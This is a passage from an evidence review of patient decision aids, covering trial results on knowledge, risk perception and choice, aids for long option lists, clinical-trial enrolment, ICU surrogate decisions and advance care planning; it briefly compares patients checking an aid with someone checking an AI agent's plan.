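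Some researchers think an unhurried conversation with a health professional is better when there are many varied features to consider, because the patient can bring up anything. The trials in the 2021 review gave this only weak support. In one trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, structured discussion improved communication about future care but had no effect on decisional conflict and left patients more distressed.

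## What the randomized trials found

Values clarification exercises are only one part of a decision aid, and most trials have compared a whole aid with usual care. The most complete collection of these trials is the latest edition of Cochrane's review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), which includes 209 randomized trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. The most common subjects were treatments for heart and circulatory disease (22 trials), bowel cancer screening (17), prostate cancer screening (15) and breast cancer treatment (15).

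The previous edition (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) excluded trials in which people made imaginary choices. Trials of real decisions are a better guide to what happens in a clinic than most of the experiments on number formats and values exercises. The main results of the 2024 edition follow. The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials (participants) | Certainty |
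|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 10.6 to 13.2 higher | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Values-choice congruence | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 (12,104) | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 (11,880) | High |
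| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Regret | 1.2 points lower out of 100, which may be chance | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 (3,707) | High |

### What the ratios mean for 100 people

Three of these results are ratios, so like "halves the risk," they leave out the starting point. The 2017 edition gives average rates for the usual-care groups in the trials it covered. Applying the 2024 ratios to those rates gives a rough picture of the absolute effects.

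| Out of 100 people | With usual care | With a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Give the correct probability | 27 | 52 |
| Make a choice that fits their informed values | 29 | 51 |
| Leave the decision to the clinician | 23 | 16 |

Decision aids help 25 more people in every 100 get the probability right, a large effect for a leaflet or a video. But 48 in every 100 people who use an aid still get it wrong, even though researchers usually ask them soon afterward.

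In the 2017 edition, the usual-care groups had an average knowledge score of 57 out of 100, so a gain of 12 points would bring it to about 69. When Sepucha and colleagues gave clinicians and breast cancer patients the same questions, clinicians scored 35 points higher. A 12-point gain from a decision aid would close only about a third of that gap, though the comparison is rough because every trial uses its own questions.

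The 10-point fall in feeling uninformed is harder to interpret. Stacey and colleagues note that people who score 25 or less on this scale tend to follow through on their decisions, while those above 38 tend to put them off. Ten points could take someone from hesitating to being ready to act, but only if they started in the middle of the scale. Average scores in the usual-care groups ranged from 11 in some trials to 61 in others.

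Decision aids take up little of clinicians' time. When patients used an aid during the visit, the visit lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average, according to eight trials. When they used it beforehand, visits were three minutes shorter, but this figure comes from only five trials with 420 people. The true effect could be anything from eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer.

The 2024 edition doubled the number of trials, and the new trials found effects in the same direction as the old ones. The estimates shrank slightly, with the gain in knowledge falling from 13.3 points to 11.9, the ratio for accurate risk perception from 2.10 to 1.94, and the ratio for congruence from 2.06 to 1.75. These changes are all well within the margin of error. They may also reflect better usual care, since a patient in 2020 could find far more on the internet than a patient in 2000.

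### Why some aids teach more than others

The average over 71 decisions covers trials with very different results. In *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids*, Gentles, Stacey and colleagues (2013) looked for the reasons in 17 trials that measured accurate risk perception. The group with the aid did better in every trial, but the ratio between the groups ranged from 1.12 to 5.28.

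The results depended most on what people knew without the aid. In Gattellari and Ward's trial of a prostate screening aid, only 10% of the comparison group gave the right probabilities. The ratio was 5.28, so about 53% of the people with the aid got them right. In the trial with the best-informed comparison group, 77% were right without the aid and the ratio was only 1.17, so about 90% were right with it. Readers of the prostate aid were much more likely to be wrong afterwards than readers of the other aid, even though the ratios make the prostate aid look far more successful.

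Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because if 77% of people already know the answer, the ratio can't go above 1.3. Gentles and colleagues therefore analyzed the trials using odds, which don't have this ceiling, and corrected for a known bias in comparisons of this kind. The pattern remained, and baseline knowledge explained about half of the variation between trials. They estimate that if half of a comparison group knows the right probability, an aid will typically raise the share to about 70%.

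The quality of the aid explained about a quarter of the variation when Gentles and colleagues analyzed it alone. They measured quality with the part of an IPDAS checklist that covers probabilities, such as whether the aid gives a time frame and both positive and negative frames. But the link disappeared when they included baseline knowledge in the same analysis, and 17 trials are too few to separate the effects of the two. Individual results are also inconclusive. Gattellari and Ward's aid scored only 54% on the checklist but had the largest ratio. An aid that scored 100% raised the share of correct answers from 18% to about 61%, and one that scored 67% raised it from 8% to about 30%.

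Low baseline knowledge may also mean different things in different trials. If a trial asks people to choose between narrow ranges of numbers, with no "unsure" option, few people in the comparison group will be right, however much they have read. Gentles and colleagues couldn't check this because most trials didn't publish their questions. Even so, decision aids seem to help most where patients have the facts wrong, so developers should find out what patients believe before writing one.

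Researchers have also asked whether aids work better when patients read them alone or with a clinician. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 58 reports of 52 trials and concluded that self-guided aids increase knowledge more. That conclusion is weak because it compares 14 trials of self-guided aids with only one trial of an aid that clinicians delivered. But in a trial of an aid about statins, described in *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* (van Weert, van Munster and colleagues, 2016), patients learned more when their clinician used the aid with them during the visit than when a researcher took them through it just before. Stacey and colleagues found similar gains in knowledge for aids used before and during visits, so timing probably isn't very important.

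### A German trial of breast cancer screening

*Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* (Reder and Kolip, 2017) reports a trial of the kind these averages summarize. Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 to regular mammograms. In 2014, Reder and Kolip wrote to 7,400 women in Westphalia-Lippe who had just reached 50 and were about to get their first invitation. About one in six (1,206) agreed to take part. Half received the screening program's standard brochure, and the other half also received an online decision aid.

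The brochure was a better comparison than many trials use because it gave the number of cancers found, deaths from breast cancer and cases of over-detection among 200 women screened for 20 years. The aid showed most of the same figures with pictures of 200 women and added deaths from all causes. It also had a values clarification exercise in which women marked each fact as a reason for or against screening (or neither), rated its importance and then chose.

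Reder and Kolip counted a choice as informed if the woman answered at least four of seven factual questions correctly and her attitude to screening matched her decision. They excluded undecided women. The table lists results first for women who had the aid, then for those who had only the brochure.

| | Before | Just after using the aid | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the knowledge test | 29% / 30% | 67% / 31% | 51% / 40% |
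| Made an informed choice | 26% / 28% | 62% / 29% | 40% / 30% |

Right after using the aid, women were twice as likely to make an informed choice as those in the brochure group, in line with the Cochrane average. Three months later, most of that advantage had disappeared.

Almost all of the gain in informed choice came from more women passing the knowledge test. In both groups, about 92% of the women who passed made an informed choice, so women who knew the facts usually acted on their attitudes, with or without the aid. The average score just after was 4.0 out of 7 with the aid and 2.9 without it. Because the pass mark lay between those two scores, a difference of about one question led to a difference of 36 percentage points.

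The same is probably true of part of the Cochrane result on congruence. Some of the trials also use a measure that counts a choice as congruent only if the person passes a knowledge test, so their gains in knowledge and congruence are partly the same gain counted twice. This overlap would help explain why whole decision aids seem to improve congruence so much while values clarification exercises add so little.

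The aid group also lost more women than the brochure group. Each group started with about 450 eligible women. Around 390 in the brochure group answered the second survey, but only about 280 did in the aid group, who had to work through the aid first. Women who gave up on the aid are missing from the results, and they may well have learned less than those who finished it. One of the seven questions was also faulty. It asked whether women who attend screening are more or less likely to die of breast cancer than women who don't, and women who did well on the other questions were less likely to get it right. Reder and Kolip removed it from their statistical model of knowledge.

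The aid seems to have changed women's intentions more than their actions. Among women who had made up their minds, 18% of those who had just used the aid planned to skip screening, compared with 10% of those given only the brochure. Three months later, 62% of each group had attended the program. Some women may have changed their minds again, and some who meant to go may not have had an appointment yet. About two-thirds had decided before the trial began, so the aid had fewer choices to influence.

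### What people chose

A decision aid hasn't failed if the attendance rate stays the same, because nobody knows the right rate for a preference-sensitive decision. For the same reason, a change in what people choose shows that the aid influenced them, but not that it improved anything. A change is still useful to know about because it shows which way people were leaning before they had the facts.

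Early trials suggested that informed patients choose less surgery. In the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues found that patients who used a decision aid were 0.79 times as likely to have major elective surgery as patients under usual care. By 2017 this ratio was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). If 40 in 100 patients would have surgery under usual care, a ratio of 0.86 means that about 34 would have it after using an aid. Cheng and colleagues, with 42 trials and nearly 10,000 people, found a ratio of 0.97 (0.90 to 1.04), or about 39 in 100, and rated the certainty of this result as very low.

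The average ratio can be close to 1 even if some aids increase surgery and others reduce it. In the two trials on lower back surgery, the ratio was 0.70. In five trials on removing healthy breasts, ovaries or the womb to prevent cancer, it was 1.12 (1.01 to 1.24), so people given an aid were slightly more likely to choose surgery. For hip and knee replacement it was 1.01. The difference between types of surgery was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.08), and the back surgery result could also be chance. But the 2017 edition contains a similar hint. Its overall reduction in surgery became clearly significant only when Stacey and colleagues removed one trial of preventive mastectomy in women with a gene that greatly raises their risk of breast cancer.

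The pattern is similar outside surgery. In the 2017 edition, people who used an aid were less likely to choose a PSA test, the blood test for prostate cancer (a ratio of 0.88, from ten trials), and more likely to start a new diabetes drug (1.65, from four trials with 447 people). The PSA result is uncertain, because *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* (2019) pooled 19 trials and found no significant effect on whether men had the test. It was also much more cautious than Cochrane about whether these aids improve men's knowledge, rating the evidence as low quality.

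These results fit better with people moving toward whichever option they had undervalued than with aids steering everyone toward less medical care. But they can't rule out that individual aids steer people, since a slanted aid would also move people in one direction.

### How good was usual care?

The measured benefit of an aid depends on what it is compared with. The 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* reports that aids raised knowledge by 13.3 points compared with usual care, but detailed aids raised it by only 5.5 points compared with simple ones. Later editions leave out trials that compare aids with each other, so the 12-point gain in the 2024 edition is the benefit of an aid over whatever patients would otherwise get, which in some trials was nothing.

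The comparison was especially weak for accurate risk perception, because Gentles and colleagues included only trials in which the comparison group received no probabilities. Some of those patients had general information or an outline of the options, and the type of information made no clear difference to the results. The trials compared people who had just read a number with people who hadn't, so we would expect the first group to do better. The finding still matters because many patients in ordinary care never get the numbers, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic that already hands out a good leaflet.

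Newer trials of aids for breast reconstruction have found different effects on decisional conflict. Cheng and colleagues pooled five trials and found that aids cut decisional conflict by more than one standard deviation, a very large effect, although results varied widely between trials. But *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* (2025) tested an aid in a setting with good standard care and found that women felt about equally well informed with and without it. They scored 18 and 19 on the scale for feeling uninformed, and scores below 25 are associated with following through on a decision. In two other trials, patients given web-based aids for the same operation knew more and felt better prepared than those given printed leaflets, but had no less decisional conflict.

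Aids can still help people who start out less sure. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, a 2025 trial in Hong Kong, studied people choosing between face-to-face therapy and guided online therapy for depression. Decisional conflict fell in people with and without the aid, but more in those with it. People with the aid also had more than twice the odds of being in the later stages of making the decision, but they were no more satisfied with the decision itself.

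The trials also provide little evidence about some of the patients who most need help. Van Weert and colleagues found 22 papers on people aged 65 and over, whose gains in knowledge and risk perception were similar to those of younger adults. But in most studies the average age was between 65 and 70, and only one of the 17 aids had been written specifically for older people. Few participants would have been as old or as ill as Susan.

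### Weaknesses in how researchers ran the trials

Of the 209 trials in the 2024 review, 34 had a high risk of bias on at least one item. Many others published too little to judge their risk of bias fully. The reviewers couldn't tell whether 100 trials had reported all their planned results, or whether 161 had kept participants and staff from knowing who was in which group. Hiding this was probably impossible in most cases, since people know whether they have just watched a video about their options.

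Knowing that she received special help may be enough to make a patient feel better informed, but it doesn't teach her how many people in 100 have a stroke. The results on feelings are therefore more vulnerable to bias than the results on knowledge.

A different weakness of knowledge scores is that each team writes its own test. In Reder and Kolip's mammography study, fewer than a third of participants passed at the start. They compare this with a Dutch survey in which 95% of women were judged to know enough, and an Australian study in which women answered more than 70% of questions correctly before getting any aid. Dutch and Australian women may be somewhat better informed, but a gap that large comes mostly from differences between the tests. The Dutch researchers asked only about concepts, such as whether false alarms occur. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* found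 17 different instruments used across 86 earlier trials.

Patients also forget what they learn from an aid. Cheng and colleagues found a knowledge gain of 0.32 standard deviations just after people used an aid. In the four trials that tested people one to six months later, the gain was 0.10, which could be chance. Forgetting hardly matters for someone who signs a consent form that afternoon, but it matters a good deal for a man who reads about PSA testing in spring and has the test in autumn, or for anyone who later has to judge whether the treatment is going as expected.

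Regret is an even weaker test. Decision aids made no real difference to it, and Cochrane's reviewers reasonably treat this as evidence that the aids do no harm. But regret is usually low anyway, and people can't regret missing an option they never heard of. Susan regretted her mastectomy only because a friend mentioned hormone therapy, and without that conversation she would have reported being satisfied on a regret questionnaire.

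### Health, adherence and cost

Decision aids don't seem to make people healthier on average. In the 2017 edition of their review, Stacey and colleagues found no difference in anxiety, general health or health related to the patient's condition. Cheng and colleagues found none in quality of life, depression, anxiety or stress among people considering surgery, though few trials measured each of these. The main exception is the trial by Jayakumar and colleagues, in which patients who used an aid with personal predictions about knee replacement had better knee function. One trial isn't enough to outweigh the others, but an aid that predicts who will do badly after surgery could plausibly improve health where a general leaflet doesn't.

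Decision aids are unlikely to change average health outcomes much. The options in a preference-sensitive decision often have similar average results, as lumpectomy and mastectomy do for survival, so moving people from one to the other won't change the average. An aid should help each person get more of the result she cares about. If Joan chose a lumpectomy to keep her bakery open, the relevant outcome a year later is whether it is open. Researchers call this a preference-linked health outcome. *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?* (Jordan 2024), a summary of the Cochrane review for clinicians, reports that none of the 209 trials measured one.

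Jordan also calls the evidence on adherence inadequate, so it isn't clear whether people who choose with an aid are more likely to stick with the treatment. The 2017 edition included six studies of cost. Costs were lower with the aid in two and similar in the other four. Health systems that pay for decision aids to save money therefore have little trial evidence that the aids will do so.

### Whether patients would notice a mistake

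There seems to be no published trial in which researchers planted an error in a decision aid to see whether patients would catch it. The outcomes that Cochrane pools wouldn't show whether patients can catch errors either. If researchers took the correct answers for a knowledge test from the aid itself, a patient who had learned a wrong figure from it would still get full marks.

The closest evidence comes from an Australian trial that tested the effect of leaving a fact out of a decision aid. *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* gave women aged 48 to 50 one of two versions of an aid on breast screening, and only one version explained over-detection. Of the women who read about over-detection, 74% intended to have screening, compared with 87% of those who read the shorter version, which appeared complete. These intentions may not last, as the German trial shows.

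Nobody asked those women whether they thought the aid was missing something. They would have had little reason to suspect it, because most women don't know about over-detection. Readers who know the subject well enough to notice the gap have less need for the aid.

The trials tested whether patients could learn from material that experts had already checked, which is a serious limit for anyone hoping to use the same approach on an AI agent's plan. The shopkeeper would have to check the plan herself and find a wrong or missing step among forty.

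## What happens when options are many or outcomes are uncertain

The most common decisions in Cochrane's review, such as whether to have a PSA test, involve few options and plenty of research. Decision aids might need both of these conditions to be useful, or only one. Some medical decisions meet one but not the other. Someone choosing a contraceptive has more than a dozen methods to consider, most of them well studied. The family of a man who can't breathe without a ventilator has two or three options but no reliable way of knowing what will happen to him.

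### Two options or four

Like many women with early breast cancer, Joan may also have to decide after her operation whether to take drugs to stop the cancer from coming back. If the tumor is estrogen receptor-positive, meaning that estrogen helps it grow, doctors recommend hormone therapy, and the remaining question is usually whether to add chemotherapy. Doctors estimated the benefit with an online calculator called Adjuvant!, and many printed out the results for patients. It showed a stacked bar for each of four options: no drugs, hormone therapy, chemotherapy, and both.

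Four bars are harder to use than two because the reader has to know which two to compare. In an invented example, 20 in 100 women like Joan would die within ten years without drugs, 12 with hormone therapy, 15 with chemotherapy and 9 with both. Joan expects to have hormone therapy, so for her chemotherapy would prevent 3 deaths per 100 women (12 − 9). But she could just as easily compare 20 with 15 and get 5, or 20 with 9 and get 11. Those differences are also correct, but they don't measure the benefit of adding chemotherapy to hormone therapy.

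In *Simpler Risk Graphics Can Improve Understanding of the Incremental Benefit*, Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2008) tested this by surveying 1,619 women aged 40 to 74 online about an imaginary patient. Each woman saw one of four displays: a copy of the calculator's display, a version without two of the options (no drugs and chemotherapy alone), a version with icon arrays instead of bars, or a version with both changes. Results for three of the displays follow, with the middle figure from The University Record's *Tool designed to help guide breast cancer treatment decisions too complex*.

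| Display | Correctly reported the added benefit of chemotherapy |
|---|---|
| Four options, bars | 51% |
| Two options, bars | 65% |
| Two options, icons | 77% |

The often-quoted jump from 51% to 77% therefore combines two changes. Removing two options from the bar chart raised accuracy by 14 points, and changing the remaining bars to icons raised it by another 12. The number of options probably mattered more than the format, because *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, reports that women who saw two options as bars also did significantly better than women who saw four options as icons. Women took a median of 28 seconds to answer with the two-option icons and 42 with the original chart. They rated the icons higher than the original bars even when the icons showed all four options.

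Accuracy improved because experts had already settled part of the decision. Removing the two options was reasonable for a woman who would take hormone therapy anyway, but a woman who couldn't tolerate it would have needed the removed bars. The test also covered only the comparison that the shorter display had isolated, so it didn't measure whether women could choose well among four options. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* points out that earlier experiments on how to picture survival after these treatments left out side effects, which are the main reason for refusing chemotherapy.

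### Fewer outcomes, or one decision at a time

Another way to shorten a display is to keep the options and remove some of the outcomes. The calculator divided each bar into women who survived, women who died of cancer, women who died of something else, and the extra survivors due to treatment. *A demonstration of "less can be more" in risk graphics* (Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2010) reports an experiment in which 832 women saw icon arrays with either all four outcomes or survival only. Of those who saw only survival, 63% correctly gave the total chance of surviving with both treatments, compared with 50% of those who saw all four outcomes. But they were no better at giving the extra benefit of chemotherapy, which is the number Joan needs. The systematic review rates the study's quality as low.

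The shorter version also reduced women's interest in adding chemotherapy, which was 43% with the survival-only picture and 50% with the full one. A second study with 714 women again found less interest with the shorter version. The researchers call the missing death figures redundant. That is true of the total, which readers can work out from the survival figure, but not of the split between causes of death. The split was the most useful fact on the page for Susan, whose heart failure was likely to kill her before the cancer did.

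Joan could also decide about hormone therapy first and chemotherapy afterward. *The benefits of discussing adjuvant therapies one at a time* (Zikmund-Fisher, Angott and Ubel, 2011) compared this with the usual all-at-once method in 1,781 women. The sequential group saw two pairs of icon arrays in turn, and the others saw four arrays together. The sequential group understood the statistics better. Among women less comfortable with numbers, those who saw everything at once were about equally interested in chemotherapy whether it reduced the risk a little or a lot, while the sequential group's interest depended on the size of the benefit. Among women more comfortable with numbers, deciding in sequence reduced interest in chemotherapy.

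This seems the best of the three methods, because nobody has to decide about hormone therapy before Joan sees the page. It works when a long option set is really a combination of shorter questions. Answering five yes-or-no questions in turn is far easier than comparing the 32 combinations they produce. The order needs some care, because in the invented figures chemotherapy prevents 5 deaths per 100 women if Joan considers it first and 3 if she considers it after hormone therapy. A sequence also can't help with a choice among 17 contraceptives, because a woman usually wants one rather than a combination.

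Unlike these experiments, the second experiment by Tiede and colleagues changed only the number of separate options people compared. People saw either three or six invented drugs for each disease. Each drug came with four numbers (benefits and side effects, on the drug and on a placebo), so six drugs meant 24 numbers instead of 12. People knew less when there were six drugs, whichever type of icon array they saw, even though the arrays stayed on the screen while they answered. Practice and being told the right answers both raised scores. Extra options therefore make the information harder to understand, but people can learn to overcome some of that difficulty.

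### How aids for longer lists shorten them

Developers have written decision aids for lists much longer than these. The designs differ mainly in who shortens the list and how.

My Birth Control is a tablet program for women waiting to see a clinician about contraception. It explains the available methods' effectiveness, side effects, return to fertility, and how and how often they are taken. Each woman answers questions about her health and which of these features matter to her, sees how her answers relate to particular methods, and ticks the ones she wants to discuss. The clinician gets a printout. She has narrowed the full list to a few methods before they meet. According to *A Web-Based Decision Tool to Improve Contraceptive Counseling*, users of similar tools said they valued filters and sorting and liked narrowing the list before the visit.

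The Mayo Clinic's Medication Choice aids, for diabetes drugs and antidepressants, are sets of cards used in the consultation. Each card compares all the drugs on one feature, such as weight change or daily routine. The clinician asks which card the patient wants to talk about first. A patient who dreads gaining weight can pick the weight card and compare five types of diabetes drug on that feature alone, instead of reading five full descriptions. She might then rule out a drug over a small weight gain when it would have suited her best on everything else. A weighted sum of all the features would avoid that mistake, but she would have to rate every drug on every feature first.

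*An Autonomy-Supportive Online Decision Aid to Assist Smokers* (Gültzow, Smit and colleagues, 2020) describes a Dutch website that groups the options for quitting smoking into three types: four forms of behavioral support, five of nicotine replacement and three of prescription drugs. Smokers can read about each type and open the details only where they seem relevant. After a values exercise, the site ranks the options for them.

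The site also advises against some methods, including acupuncture, hypnotherapy and e-cigarettes. Shortening the list of options this way depends on the evidence available at the time. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2022) later found high-certainty evidence that e-cigarettes with nicotine help more people quit than nicotine replacement does. A smoker who followed the 2020 advice would have skipped an option that could have been her best chance of quitting, whatever its long-term safety.

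Users can also shorten the list themselves. Dolan, Veazie and Russ (2013), in *Development and initial evaluation of a treatment decision dashboard*, put nine treatments for knee arthritis on one screen, with separate windows for pain relief, side effects, interactions with other drugs, cost and how to take them. Buttons let people remove a drug from the screen or set priorities. Of 25 volunteers, 14 removed at least one drug and five used the priority buttons. The volunteers spent an average of 4.6 minutes on the task and rated the program about 6 out of 7 for ease of use.

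### What these aids improved

The table gives results from randomized trials of aids for four of these decisions. The smoking trial tested an older Dutch paper aid that researchers sent by mail. *The Diabetes Mellitus Medication Choice Decision Aid* (Mullan, Montori and colleagues, 2009) reports the trial of the diabetes cards, and *Shared Decision Making for Antidepressants in Primary Care* (LeBlanc, Herrin and colleagues, 2015) reports the trial of the antidepressant cards. The contraception results come partly from the *Results Summary* published by PCORI, the US research institute that paid for the trial.

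| Aid | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| My Birth Control (758 women) | Knowledge on 11 of 24 measures; top score for feeling informed (51% against 43%) and for feeling certain (42% against 33%) | Still using the same method after seven months (57% against 60%); unplanned pregnancies; overall satisfaction with the visit |
| Diabetes cards (85 patients) | About one more right answer out of ten; involvement in the decision 22 points higher on the 100-point OPTION scale | Blood sugar; taking the drugs as prescribed, which was slightly better with usual care |
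| Antidepressant cards (301 patients) | Knowledge 9.5 points higher out of 100; involvement 16 points higher; more comfort with the decision | Taking the drugs as prescribed; symptoms of depression |
| Older Dutch smoking aid | Not smoking after six months (20.2% against 13.6%) | Use of any of the forms of help that it described |

Each set of cards raised patients' knowledge scores by roughly 10 points out of 100, close to the 12-point average in Cochrane's review. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but a list of five or a dozen drugs didn't stop patients from learning. The cards also got patients much more involved in the conversation, and the antidepressant visits took no more time than usual.

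It's less clear that patients made better choices from the list. The contraception researchers mainly measured whether women kept using their method, because a woman who gets one that suits her should stick with it. But she might also switch because she has learned about a better one, and the researchers later doubted how well this measure reflects what patients want. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same clinics and may have shared what they learned, which would hide some of the benefit. With the smoking aid, more people quit, but they were no more likely to use a nicotine patch, a drug or a counselor, so the aid seems to have encouraged them to try quitting rather than helped them choose a method.

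A long list without a way to shorten it seems to work less well. *Decisional needs and interventions for young women considering contraceptive options* includes a US trial that compared 2,284 young women with and without access to a website about 17 methods. Those with access were more familiar with the methods but knew no more about which ones work better. In interviews about another tool, with 16 methods, users said it helped them narrow down the options, though some wanted information it left out, such as effects on sexual pleasure.

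Certain contraceptive methods are unsafe with certain illnesses, so some people have fewer options and face more risk if they choose wrongly. *A Web-Based Contraception Decision Tool for Individuals With Health Conditions* (Palazzolo, Aikens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of a tool for these patients in US clinics. A program that applies medical rules can remove an unsafe method with some confidence, and those rules are a stronger reason to shorten the list than a patient's first impressions.

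The arthritis dashboard shows how making a list of options easy to shorten can go wrong. Its most popular treatment, chosen by 11 people, was chondroitin, a food supplement with a low risk of side effects and interactions. Dolan and colleagues hid the treatments' names and took the pain relief figures from a published analysis, so the volunteers chose sensibly from what they saw. But *Effects of glucosamine, chondroitin, or placebo in patients with osteoarthritis of hip or knee* (Wandel, Jüni and colleagues, 2010) pooled ten large trials and found that chondroitin did not reduce joint pain by an amount patients would notice. The volunteers could not have learned this by sorting and filtering, because the dashboard gave one number for pain relief and no sign of how reliable it was.

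### Joining a clinical trial

Researchers run a clinical trial because they don't know which treatment is better, so a person deciding whether to join can't have good figures for the main outcome. The person also gives up control over which treatment they get, since chance decides, and may be joining partly to help future patients. Coyle, Gillies and van der Graaf (2020) also point out in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* that people who join trials often underestimate the risks.

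Coyle and colleagues found seven studies of how to present probabilities to potential clinical trial participants. The findings conflicted, and no method was clearly best, although counts such as "5 in 100" and some pictures looked promising. All seven studies used hypothetical trials. Five gave risks only for the experimental drug, so participants could not fairly compare it with the alternative.

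Some of them also gave people numbers that a real trial couldn't have. One consent form said that, of 100 people taking a new heart drug, 95 would substantially improve their chance of survival and 5 would die of heart disease. Doctors who knew that would have little reason to run the trial. Studies like these can test whether people prefer gains or losses, but we can't learn much from them about how to explain a risk that nobody has measured.

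Few studies have tested complete decision aids for people deciding whether to join a clinical trial. Cochrane's *Decision aids for people considering taking part in clinical trials* (2015) found only one, which was too small to show whether the aids help.

An aid can still teach people what is known. In *Impact of a decision aid about stratified ovarian cancer risk-management* (2017), Meisel, Freeman and colleagues gave 1,031 women a website about PROMISE, a British research program that would use genetic tests and other information to decide who should be screened for ovarian cancer. Half saw a five-page version and half an eight-page version. The researchers expected women to learn more from the shorter version, but they learned equally well from both. Across both groups, scores on facts about ovarian cancer rose from 5.7 to 6.8 out of 10, and 74% of women said they would take part.

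In 2015, when Meisel and colleagues ran their survey, no one knew whether this kind of screening saves lives, which was what women most needed to know. In 2021, UKCTOCS, a trial with more than 200,000 women, reported that screening women in the general population had not reduced deaths from ovarian cancer. Screening only women at high risk could still turn out differently. The survey's knowledge questions covered facts such as the average lifetime risk (1 in 50) and whether the genetic test needs a blood sample, but none asked whether women understood that the benefit was unproven. A woman could have answered every question correctly and still believed that the test would protect her. IPDAS 5.0 wouldn't have required the writers to correct that belief, because describing uncertainty is now optional.

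### Deciding for a patient on a ventilator

Relatives of intensive care patients have few options but face a great deal of uncertainty. *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (Cox, White and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with 277 patients who had been on ventilators for a long time and couldn't decide for themselves, and 416 relatives or other decision-makers. The decision-makers had to say whether doctors should continue full treatment, limit it or focus on comfort. The aid explained these options, estimated the patient's chance of living another year, and asked what the patient would have wanted.

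The aid was meant to bring the relatives' expectations closer to the doctors', but it didn't. Relatives who used it gave the patient a median 86% chance of surviving a year, compared with 92.5% among those with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors' median estimate was 50%, and a tested prediction model gave 56%. Among relatives who used the aid, 43% favored more aggressive treatment than they said the patient would have wanted. Decisional conflict fell slightly more among relatives who used the aid than among the others, so they felt better about the decision without being better informed about the likely result.

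Neither a short list of options nor a numerical estimate helped in this trial. The 56% describes a group of similar patients, and relatives may think they know something about this man that the model doesn't include. Sometimes they are right. They may also be unable to say out loud that he will probably die. Whatever the reason, the trial doesn't fit the usual account of decision aids, in which people lack a fact and the aid supplies it.

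A decision aid can still help when the outcome for one person is uncertain. *Strategies to improve interpersonal communication along the continuum* includes a trial with 201 women facing an extremely premature birth, in which an aid explained the options and their likely risks and benefits. Doctors can't predict how a particular baby will do, but hospitals have records of many babies born at the same stage. Women who used the aid knew significantly more than those who didn't, and decisional conflict was low in both groups.

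### Planning for an illness that hasn't happened

Advance care planning means discussing and recording what care a person would want if they became too ill to decide. It is the main subject of the aids certified in Washington State, and probably the hardest test for a decision aid, because the person doesn't yet know which illness they will have.

Better descriptions can help people imagine such a future. In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009) asked 200 people aged 65 or over what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. All heard a description of the disease, and about half also watched a two-minute video of a patient with it. Of those who saw the video, 86% wanted care aimed only at comfort, compared with 64% of the others. Six weeks later, 6% of the video group and 29% of the others had changed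 their minds.

More stable answers suggest that watching the video helped people understand what they were deciding, but they could also mean that one striking video left a lasting impression. A video of a contented patient at a good nursing home might have produced equally stable answers in the opposite direction. Six weeks is also short compared with the years such a plan may have to last.

Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), doctors who had spent years promoting advance care planning, argue in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that it rests on a mistaken idea of how people decide. A plan works only if people know what they would want in situations they have never been in, someone records it, the record is at hand years later, and doctors and relatives apply it to circumstances that may not match. Decisions near the end of life are emotional and uncertain, and people's wishes change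 as they get ill. They also say research has mostly failed to show that planning makes care fit patients' goals. They would rather train doctors, and prepare patients and the people who will speak for them, to make decisions when the time comes.

Suppose a man of 60 writes that he never wants to be on a ventilator, because he is picturing years attached to a machine. At 70 he gets pneumonia and would probably recover after five days on a ventilator. His instructions clearly rule this out, and following them would kill him, even though he wrote them with long-term ventilation in mind.

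Defenders reply with evidence that planning can work. In *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care in elderly patients* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010), 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over in Australia either had planning conversations with trained staff or did not. Fifty-six died within six months. Among them, staff knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had the conversations (86%) and 8 of the 27 who did not (30%). Relatives of patients who had planned also suffered less stress, anxiety and depression.

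McMahan, Tellez and Sudore (2021) reviewed 69 trials in *Deconstructing the Complexities of Advance Care Planning Outcomes* and gave critics a different reply. Planning often helped relatives understand what the patient wanted and reduced their distress, though results were mixed on whether care matched the patient's goals. McMahan and colleagues think critics have judged planning by the outcome that is hardest to measure. Sudore and Terri Fried had already argued in 2010 that planning should prepare people for decisions in the moment rather than make those decisions years ahead.

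These positions are closer than they sound. The patients who benefited in the Australian trial were over 80, in the hospital and within months of death, so they could foresee their circumstances fairly well. Morrison and colleagues' objection applies much more to a healthy 60-year-old filling in a form about ventilators. And if the purpose of planning is to choose a spokesperson and talk to them, both sides want much the same thing. The objection does rule out a decision aid that lists treatments for an unknown future illness and treats the ticked boxes as settled choices.

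### Why missing evidence is the harder problem

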